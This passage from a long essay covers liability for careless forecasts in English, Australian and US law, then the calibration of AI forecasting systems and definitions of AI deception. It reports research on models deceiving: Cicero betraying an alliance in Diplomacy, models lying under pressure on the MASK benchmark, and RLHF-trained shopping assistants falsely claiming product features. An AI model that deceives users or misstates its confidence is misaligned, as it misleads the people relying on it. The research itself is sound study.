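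Esso's lawyer argued that the forecast was only an honest opinion. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment, agreed that Esso had not guaranteed sales of 200,000 gallons. But he held that Esso had guaranteed that it made the forecast with reasonable care and skill, and that it broke this guarantee when it gave Mardon the old figure.

Denning held that Esso was also liable for negligence, even if it had guaranteed nothing. On his principle, people who have or claim special knowledge must take reasonable care over information or opinions they give to induce someone to sign a contract with them. If they are careless and the other person signs as a result, they must pay for the loss. This principle gives a fairly precise answer to Shiffrin's question about when one person becomes responsible for another's beliefs. Esso knew the town's traffic and the sales of similar stations and wanted Mardon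 to rely on that knowledge, and he did.

In the older New Zealand case *Bisset v Wilkinson* (1927), there was no such difference in knowledge. A farmer selling land said it would carry 2,000 sheep. Nobody had ever used the land as a sheep farm, and the buyers were as able to judge its capacity as he was. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, treated his statement as a mere opinion and held that he was not liable.

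The judges in Mardon's case disagreed about whether Esso's managers had been sincere. Lord Justice Ormrod thought they had "unquestionably" acted in good faith. Lord Justice Shaw doubted that anyone who repeated the figure after the change of plan could have had real confidence in it, though Leitch had told Mardon that he was confident. The court would have had to settle this in a fraud case, but here it made no difference because the forecast was careless either way.

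A failed forecast alone would not have made Esso liable. Ormrod explained that Esso would not have broken its guarantee if the station had missed the target because of an unforeseen traffic diversion or a rival station across the street. He also thought the estimate had been reasonable in 1961. Repeating it to Mardon in 1963 was unreasonable because Esso knew by then that drivers wouldn't see the pumps. Forecasters therefore need good grounds when they give the client the forecast, even if they worked out the number earlier.

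The court let Mardon recover his lost capital and his overdraft, but not the profits he would have made on 200,000 gallons a year, because Esso had never promised him those sales. The damages were meant to put him where he would have been if he had never heard the forecast and had invested his money elsewhere.

### Forecasts in Australian consumer law

Mardon had to show that Esso had been careless, and Esso's internal documents helped him. Most clients know much less than he did about how a forecaster arrived at a number. Australia has a rule that makes it easier for these clients to sue.

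Businesses in Australia must not engage in misleading or deceptive conduct. Section 4 of the Australian Consumer Law, reproduced in Australian Contract Law's *Misleading representations with respect to future matters*, applies this ban to forecasts. Courts must treat a statement about a future matter as misleading if the speaker "does not have reasonable grounds" for making it, even if the speaker honestly believed it. But a statement about the future isn't misleading simply because it turns out to be false, according to Australian Contract Law's *Misleading conduct*.

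The forecaster must first produce some evidence of reasonable grounds for the forecast. Otherwise, the court must assume that there were none. Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar association, describes this as an "evidential burden", which is lighter than a burden of proof. Once the forecaster has offered some evidence, such as a builder's schedule, the court weighs it in the usual way, and the client still has to prove the case.

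Requiring forecasters to show their grounds is sensible because they know what the forecast was based on and the client usually doesn't. But it can be hard on forecasters who keep poor notes. An engineer who studied a bridge carefully five years ago but threw away the file may have had excellent grounds for a forecast and be unable to show them.

The grounds also have to match the confidence of the forecast. In 2015 the Federal Court of Australia, under an earlier version of the same rule, had to decide whether a company had said that a ban *could* be overturned or, emphatically, that it *would* be, and whether the company had objectively reasonable grounds. A favorable test result might support the first statement but not the second. Similarly, evidence for a 70% chance that a bridge will open gives a forecaster reasonable grounds to say that it will probably open, but not to put the chance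 at 95%.

A second defendant's state of mind did matter in that case. The regulator wanted to hold this defendant liable for taking part in the company's conduct, so the court also had to consider whether the defendant knew that the statement was misleading and lacked reasonable grounds. The person who makes a forecast can therefore be liable without guilty knowledge, but an accomplice cannot.

Section 4 covers only statements about the future, which can be hard to identify. The supermarket chain Woolworths sold disposable plates and cutlery labeled "biodegradable and compostable". Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, argued that the label was a prediction of what would happen to the products once thrown away, so Woolworths had to produce evidence of its grounds. The law firm Maddocks points out in *Broken down* that this approach would have spared the regulator much of the work of disproving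 product claims.

The ACCC lost the case and lost again on appeal in 2020. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Predicting the future for green claims*, the appeal court upheld the finding that the label was not misleading. The judges took the label to describe the products as they already were. By the same reasoning, "This bridge can carry 40-ton trucks" describes the bridge, while "This bridge will open by June" is a forecast, so whoever says it has to produce the evidence.

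### The American test for deceptive advertising

American law goes further than Australia's in one respect, because it applies the word "deceptive" itself to careless claims. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices without defining them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces the ban, worked out a definition from decided cases. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) listed three elements of deception:

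1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The statement, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

None of these concerns what the seller believed or wanted, though intent can still help prove a case. For example, the FTC presumes that a consumer's interpretation of an advertisement is reasonable if it is the one the seller intended.

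The second element protects sellers from liability for unusual misreadings. The FTC quotes an earlier decision about "Danish pastry". A few people may believe it comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio who sells it isn't legally deceiving them. If reasonable consumers understand a claim in two ways, however, and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond. Terminally ill people may be especially ready to believe in a cure.

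Small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people often read only the headline. If a forecaster advertises "95%" in large type and mentions only at the bottom of the page that 70% of such forecasts come true, the advertisement could still be deceptive. Printing the two figures side by side probably wouldn't be.

The FTC is more lenient about opinions than about factual claims, as long as consumers understand where an opinion comes from and how far to trust it. It will still act if the seller doesn't honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis. The Supreme Court later applied a similar rule to opinions in Omnicare's registration statement.

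In a second policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it, because consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew there was none. Making the claim without that basis is therefore deceptive. If an advertisement mentions specific support, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that much. Otherwise, what counts as reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would want.

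These factors help to separate negligence from a mere mistake. Suppose a phone call to the builder would cost B $50 of working time and reduce the client's chance of signing a useless $20,000 lease from 30% to 5%. The call would save the client an average of $5,000 (0.25 × $20,000), so skipping it is negligent. If the only way to improve the forecast were a $100,000 survey of the riverbed, B could reasonably skip it, as long as B didn't state more confidence than the available evidence supported.

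Both rules are still current. A proposed FTC policy on AI companies, published in July 2026, describes deception in the same terms, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The latest edition of the law firm Venable's *Inside the Ad Law Tool Kit* advises advertisers to have a reasonable basis before they make an objective claim.

### Verdicts on B and C

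The English, Australian and American rules all judge a forecast by the grounds for it when it was made. The FTC applies this most strictly. An advertiser who makes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if later evidence proves it true, although the agency often decides such a case isn't worth bringing. So B, who had only a rumor, would have been in the wrong even if the bridge had opened on the first of June.

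The table assumes that B and C sell forecasts to the public and that each client leased a shop near the bridge because of the 95% figure.

| Rule | B, if the bridge stays shut | B, if the bridge opens | C, if the bridge stays shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as in Mardon's case | Liable | Careless, but the client has lost nothing | Not liable |
| Section 4 in Australia | Misleading | Misleading, but the client has lost nothing | Not misleading, if C can produce the evidence |
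| FTC rules | Deceptive | Deceptive, though the FTC might not act | Probably not deceptive |

The outcome does matter in the middle column, because a client who has lost nothing has little reason to sue, so careless forecasters mostly face lawsuits when they are also unlucky. A regulator can act sooner, which is one advantage of giving enforcement to an agency like the FTC.

B's best defense is to deny being an expert. If B were a neighbor passing on gossip, and the client had heard the same rumor, B would be like the farmer with the sheep. A neighbor who isn't in business would also fall outside the Australian and American rules. But people who charge for forecasts invite clients to assume they have checked, and stating an exact figure like 95% strengthens that impression.

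C is safe under the first two rules, provided that C kept the evidence. The FTC's rule about double meanings could still make C liable. If many reasonable clients take "95%" to mean that the bridge will certainly open, C's forecast conveys something false to them, however good the evidence behind it. C could address this by adding that about one in twenty such forecasts fails. That seems fair to ask of a professional who knows how clients read the number, but the rule makes C's liability depend partly on how well other people understand probability.

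### Whether the wording of a statute settles anything

Congress and the FTC have called careless claims "deceptive" for decades. Because the people who write and apply laws are competent speakers of English, this usage could be taken as evidence that deception doesn't require intent.

The Australian law gives this argument little support. Its general ban covers conduct that is "misleading or deceptive", so conduct can break it without being deceptive. Section 4 uses only the word "misleading". Philosophers who think deception requires intent agree that people can mislead each other by accident, so they can accept everything in section 4. The section also requires courts to treat certain forecasts as misleading, and a legislature can require this whatever the word ordinarily means.

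The American usage is better evidence, because the FTC applies "deceptive" to sellers who believed what they said. But the FTC also calls an advertisement deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, even if it has misled no one. On every account discussed so far, deceiving someone requires having an effect on them. Since the legal term differs from the philosophical one on this point, which nobody in the philosophical debate disputes, it can't be a reliable guide to whether deception requires intent.

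The explanation may be partly grammatical. In ordinary English, "deceptive" often just means "likely to mislead". A calm sea can be deceptive even though it intends nothing and there may be no sailors there to mislead. B's forecast was deceptive in that sense, and the FTC is using the word normally. It doesn't follow that B *deceived* the client, just as calling the sea deceptive doesn't imply that it deceives sailors.

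Lawmakers can protect clients from careless forecasts without calling the forecasts fraud. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell left this kind of law to Parliament, which passed the Directors Liability Act 1890 the following year. The Act made directors liable for untrue statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them, but it did not call careless directors frauds.

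## The stated confidence of AI forecasting systems, and their record

E, an invented forecasting system, gives some events a 95% chance of happening, but only 70% of them happen. Researchers have measured the calibration of many real AI forecasting systems and found that some are about as overconfident as E, while others are close to calibrated.

### How a system arrives at a probability

Specialized forecasting systems put a language model through several steps, whereas a chatbot can answer a question about the future in one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Several copies of a model, called agents, research the same question separately. Each chooses its own news searches, reads the results, searches again, and writes its reasoning and a probability. The answers often differ because one agent misses an article or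 relies too heavily on the wrong historical average. A supervisor agent then reads all the reasoning, runs more searches to settle the disagreements, and produces a combined forecast.

The last step is a statistical adjustment, so the probability a client sees may be one that no agent produced. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. They correct for this with Platt scaling, which applies a formula to the odds. If the formula squares the odds, for example, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1), and 90% becomes almost 99%. Other developers cap their bots' probabilities. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, 38% of the winning bots in one of its tournaments did this, probably because a single confident mistake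 can erase a season's gains.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes trying a forecasting system made by the startup FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as colds, and he asked the system how likely it was that the US rate of these infections would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. It reasoned that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that clinical trials and approval would take up most of the available time, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness, among other reasons.

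A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement among the three forecasts is mildly reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same articles and made the same mistake. A 7% chance that the rate will halve implies 93% confidence that it won't, which is close to the confidence of the bridge forecast. Nobody can check the forecast until 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the US doesn't routinely count colds.

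### Accuracy in late 2026

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions, which cover figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

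In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a difference of the observed size would be unsurprising if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

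The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. Newer systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they do best in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An outside analysis, *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), supports this suspicion. It found that none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench beat the market price on market questions, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

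The Metaculus Cup is a live contest in which hundreds of people and bots forecast events over about four months. Entrants score the most points by keeping their forecasts closest to the truth for longest, so the Cup rewards frequent updating, which software does very well. On September 5, 2026, an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. The newspaper also reported that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

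Earlier in the year, Metaculus tested bots against stronger opponents by having ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answer the same 99 questions. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, a margin small enough to be due to chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. People still had nine of the ten best individual scores.

AI systems are roughly level with very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but these questions are still hard for everyone. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave 287 questions to agents built on recent models. The best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the leading agents did about as well as the market.

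### Calibration

A good accuracy score can hide overconfidence like E's. Suppose a system gives a 95% chance in one forecast out of ten, only 70% of those events happen, and all its other forecasts are calibrated. The overconfidence adds just

0.1 × (0.95 − 0.70)² = 0.006

to its average Brier score. That is less than a third of the gap between the best model and the superforecasters in 2025, so a system could match superforecasters while remaining as overconfident as E at the top of the scale.

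Researchers usually summarize calibration with the "expected calibration error". They sort forecasts into ranges, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and find the gap between the average forecast and how often the events happened in each range. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more forecasts. This average can hide E's fault too. The system just described would have an error of only 0.025, though its 95% forecasts were off by 0.25. A client who wants to know how often its 95% forecasts come true needs the figures for that range.

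*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) reports such figures for five chatbots, which answered 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi without searching the web. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated. The table combines some of Nel's ranges.

| Range of forecasts | Average forecast | How often the event happened | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
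| 0–20% | 10% | 19% | 68 |
| 20–40% | 30% | 34% | 73 |
| 40–60% | 50% | 34% | 70 |
| 60–80% | 69% | 64% | 53 |
| 80–90% | 85% | 69% | 16 |
| 90–100% | 95% | 70% | 20 |

The bottom row almost exactly matches E's record of 14 successes in 20 forecasts. With so few forecasts, E's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, but as in D's case, six misses are too many to blame on bad luck.

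The other chatbots appear to have done far worse, but some of them probably misunderstood the task. Nel asked for the probability that the answer was "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once, even though 60% of the questions resolved as "no", so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. A fairer comparison is how often each chatbot was right when it stated more than 90% confidence, which ranged from 68% to 85% across the five.

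Models do better when they have current information. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models news and market prices for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. Strong models such as GPT-5 had a calibration error of about 0.04, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when its forecast was above 90% or below 10%.

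In the newer test by Wang and colleagues, whose agents did their own research but could not see market prices, the calibration error was 0.058 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5, although the two were almost equally accurate. GPT-6 Astra's error may be due entirely to chance, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten probability ranges would still show an error of about 0.06.

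Some AI forecasters are overconfident and others are underconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), agents forecast the results of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities were too high on average, and those of Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that four agents were underconfident about their favorites, though favorites did unusually well in that tournament. But every model in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) was overconfident in yes-or-no forecasts of scientific advances. Not every system shows the hedging that Alur and colleagues corrected, either. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a system based on GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), its Brier score got slightly worse.

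The wording of the request also matters, because a model's rating of its own confidence is different from a forecast. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated their overall confidence. The probabilities were roughly calibrated. The favored result came true 50% of the time in the least confident group and 73% in the most confident, so the ratings were informative, but they weren't probabilities of being right. A client who asks a chatbot "How confident are you?" and is told "95%" may be wrong to treat that as a 95% chance that the forecast is correct.

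The largest gap is in a model's forecasts of its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 unsolved geometry problems and gave itself an average chance of 62% of solving each one. It solved nine, or 10%. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given a chance between 80% and 89%.

### Conditional and long-range forecasts

Clients often want to know what will happen if they do something, such as whether a bridge will open on time if they hire a second contractor. These conditional forecasts are harder to test because the condition may never be met. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around the summer of 2025. Researchers at the institute think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters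 at conditional forecasts, but expect gradual improvement.

There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the shortest-range ones. No system from 2026 can have a record of 14-year forecasts. Relying on a system's short-range record instead assumes that it forecasts events in 2040 as well as it forecasts events next month.

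That assumption is especially doubtful when the world is changing quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. One miss at 95% confidence proves little, and several related misses may have a single cause, but a forecaster who starts from historical averages will keep making this kind of error while progress speeds up.

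Forecasts of related events can be checked against each other before the outcomes are known. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. Yuan and colleagues found that systems often break such rules when they answer each question separately. They trained a second model to compare the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, which reduced the contradictions by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9%. A client could run a similar check on FutureSearch by asking for the chance that infections will fall by at least a quarter. If the answer were below 7%, at least one of the two forecasts would be wrong. Passing the check wouldn't prove much, though, because consistent forecasts can all be too confident.

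### Why a published record can look too good

Developers often test systems on past events because the outcomes are already known. But the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it while searching, for example on a page with an old date that contains newer text. Wang and colleagues used a second model to screen about 300,000 web pages, and it withheld 16% of them because they contained later information or had no clear date. In 2025, Alur and colleagues reported superforecaster-level accuracy on past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that leaks affected 1.65% of their search results and does not treat the accuracy result as conclusive.

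Leaks can distort calibration even more than accuracy, because a system with access to the answer will state very high confidence in it. The leaked answers then inflate its record, much as forecasts of events whose outcome is certain would inflate D's. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid this problem by using questions about events that haven't happened yet.

Statistical corrections can similarly make a record look better than it is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) states that its calibration results may be optimistic, because the data used to fit the correction could include other forecasts for the same question.

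Selection is a separate problem, because people tend to hear about results that are unusually good. One of Preseen's founders used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times reports that this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Luck can produce returns this large. If 65,536 people each staked $35 on a coin toss and kept betting everything they had, on average one would win 16 times in a row and finish with $2.3 million. Luck is a poor explanation if the founder's system spread its money over hundreds of bets, as such systems can, but the result is still a bad guide to what other users should expect. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that about 69% of traders on Polymarket, a rival market, lose money. When Yang and colleagues simulated bets based on GPT-5's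 forecasts, the bets returned 94 cents per dollar.

Even a trading profit wouldn't prove that E is well calibrated. Suppose E gives an event a 95% chance, the true chance is 70%, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 60 cents. Buying the contract earns 10 cents on average, even though E is badly overconfident. A trader can profit as long as E's forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability, but a client deciding whether to sign a lease needs the forecast itself to be accurate.

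### Whether E is typical

E's record is typical of late-2025 chatbots that answered without searching, at least when they were more than 90% sure, but not of strong models with access to current news. Those models' average calibration errors on short-range questions have mostly been between 4 and 11 percentage points, and some of those errors come from too little confidence. Nobody has enough results to judge calibration on conditional forecasts or forecasts many years ahead.

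The best specialized systems are hard to judge from their rankings, because the reports on ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments compare scores and don't show how often forecasts of 95% came true. A system with E's fault could still score well. A buyer could ask the seller for that figure. As with D, about 20 independent forecasts at 95% would usually be enough to reveal a record like E's, and they would cost $160 at FutureSearch's price of $8 each.

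## Whether an AI forecasting system can deceive

A seller who knows E's record can use E's "95%" to deceive a client. It is harder to say whether E itself can deceive anyone, because people disagree about whether software has beliefs or intentions. AI researchers have defined deception for software in several ways, and E counts as deceptive under some of these definitions but not others.

### Definitions that do not require intent

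In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. A system doesn't need literal beliefs or goals to meet this definition. One of their main examples is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest. In one game, playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. England's false belief was not accidental, because it helped Cicero win.

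E's record shows that its overconfidence is systematic. Whether it serves an outcome other than the truth depends on how the developers trained E. E's overconfidence fits the definition of deception if they rewarded forecasts that pleased customers, but if they rewarded only accurate forecasts, E is just bad at finding the truth.

Park and colleagues also count models as deceptive when they repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because training rewarded those models for imitating human text. This seems too broad, since language models generally start by learning to imitate text, and almost any error they picked up that way would count as deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model may repeat a falsehood only because its training made those words likely.

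Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, start from biologists' accounts of animal signals. They formally define an output as deceptive if it gives someone a belief that differs from the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. This definition doesn't require intent, but it does require the system to have something like a belief. If E's internal estimate is also 95%, a client who accepts the figure shares E's belief, so E is not deceptive. But elsewhere Chen and colleagues refer only to *false* beliefs, and by that wording E could be deceptive even if its internal estimate were 95%.

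They also try to distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model invents something plausible. A model may invent a citation because it has no access to real ones, and this is still only an error if the citation happens to impress a user. By their account, it is deception only if the system produces such falsehoods more often when they bring a greater benefit, does so reliably in similar situations, and benefits because people act on believing them. E's record meets the reliability condition but doesn't show whether E's overconfidence grows when there is more to gain.

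*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest definition. It adopts Park and colleagues' account but drops the requirement that the system be pursuing an outcome other than the truth, so any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs is deceptive. The paper divides deception into behavioral and strategic. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The deception is behavioral if the chatbot lacks the facts and produces a likely-sounding sentence, or if training rewarded it for agreeing with users. It is strategic if the chatbot has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, and makes the claim because the user's false belief would serve that objective.

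Under this scheme, E's overconfidence is at least behavioral deception, whatever caused it. To show that it is also strategic, researchers would need evidence that E pursues an objective, represents misleading the client as a way to achieve it, and states 95% for that reason.

### What would count as evidence of an aim

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that researchers can test without access to a system's internal states. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action once another action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed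 anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Like Duff's similar test, this one excludes side effects that the agent merely foresees.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they had instructed to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not when the question mentioned an apple instead. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

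In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) define deception using a similar notion of intention. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. They illustrate this with a war game. A player, who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, chooses whether to defend or retreat. The opponent sees this choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

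The opponent does best by attacking only players who retreat. A weak player therefore scores 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak player would retreat and score 3. It defends only to prevent an attack, so it intends the opponent's decision not to attack and deceives the opponent about its strength.

This definition requires an intent to influence what someone *does*, whereas the traditional philosophical definition requires an intent to cause a false belief. It is therefore closer to the law of deceit, which requires that the speaker intended someone to rely on a statement. As in Carson's looser wording, the deceiver only has to lack the belief, so a system that stated "95%" without any estimate of its own could meet the definition.

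Researchers could test E by adding a sentence to its instructions saying that the client has already signed the lease. If E's forecast dropped from 95% to 70%, that would suggest that getting the client to sign was a reason for the higher figure. If it stayed at 95%, E might not have had that aim, or it might have had others too. For example, if E also aimed to earn a good rating, it would still have a reason to say 95%, so the researchers would have to guarantee both the signature and the rating.

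Another of Ward and colleagues' examples shows how this kind of test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm. Similarly, a signed lease might change E's forecast because the client may know something about the bridge, which would make the lease evidence. The researchers should therefore also try sentences that convey the same evidence without settling what the client will do.

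Shkolnikov warns against inferring an aim from output that merely looks deceptive. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and doesn't admit it. That looks like a cover-up, but the program stayed silent because of a coin toss, not in order to mislead anyone.

Language models also usually choose words partly at random, so E might favor "70%" and occasionally print "95%" by chance. Repeating the question would reveal this. If E consistently favored 95%, researchers could compare its forecasts for clients who hope the bridge will open with its forecasts for clients who hope it won't. If E is merely overconfident, it should exaggerate the chance of whichever outcome it thinks more likely, regardless of what the client hopes. If it exaggerates only the chance of the outcome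 the client hopes for, it is responding to the client, though perhaps only to please them. To test whether E's answer depends on its potential to mislead the client, researchers could vary whether the client already knows the right figure. In Shkolnikov's own experiments on two families of models, what the recipient knew could affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

Asking E afterwards why it said 95% would be less useful. E calculates its reply from text that now includes the question, so it may have produced the explanation only after making the forecast.

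Even good evidence of an aim doesn't show where the aim came from. Shkolnikov compares a model that follows a deceptive prompt to a person who reads out a misleading script. That comparison is relevant to who thought of the deception, but not to whether E deceives anyone. An employee who knowingly misleads clients because a manager ordered it still deceives them, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside the system.

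### Stated and internal confidence

E's confidence is insincere if the stated 95% differs from E's own credence, but it isn't obvious what that credence is. It could be the probability E's model assigns to the word "yes", the average of its answers when someone asks the same question many times, or its answer when nothing is at stake. These figures may differ. Park and colleagues draw on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of its role in a system, not because of what the system is made of. On this view, a figure that E used consistently in its reasoning and recommendations would be a good candidate for a credence. Other philosophers would also require the right kind of internal representation.

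A forecasting system can state a figure that differs from its internal one without being insincere. If a correction such as Platt scaling makes the system's forecasts more accurate, the corrected figure is the whole system's best estimate, even if no part of the system produced that number before the correction.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what models state under pressure with what they state when they have no reason to lie. Many earlier tests of "honesty" measured knowledge, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more. MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a claim whose truth the researchers know. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask about the claim neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two indirect questions. If the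 neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if it makes a definite statement under pressure that contradicts this belief.

A model can therefore be wrong without lying, or lie by saying something true that it believes is false, as Sartre's prisoner did. Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's Grok 2. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples, partly because models often avoided answering. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now out of date, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the correlations show that accuracy can rise while honesty falls.

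A language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels in 86% of a sample of 150. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with the benchmark 84% of the time. Shkolnikov's worry about after-the-fact reports applies to these replies, but MASK doesn't depend on them, because it also has the neutral answers.

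MASK is better evidence that models are insincere than that they intend to deceive. Its designers wrote scenarios in which an intent to mislead was likely, but didn't test whether the models had one. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of prompt, which include direct requests for disinformation and drafts containing falsehoods for the model to continue. In such cases, the user supplies the aim of misleading people.

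The benchmark also wouldn't catch A's kind of exaggeration, because it tests for definite statements that contradict a belief. But some of its claims are about numbers, such as the US poverty rate, and researchers could adapt it to forecasts. They could ask E several times for the chance that the bridge will open, then ask again after telling it that the client renews only when forecasts sound firm. E would be insincere, like A, if its answer rose from 70% to 95%, and more like D if it said 95% every time.

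Omissions would still go undetected. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all tested for false content, but only 18% tested whether relevant truths were left out. A system that sincerely states 95% confidence and doesn't mention its track record would pass most of these tests.

### Indifference to the truth

Training can widen the gap between what a model states and what it internally represents. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly. The models acted as shopping assistants for a customer who wanted a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often Meta's Llama-3-8b claimed the product had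 the feature.

| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

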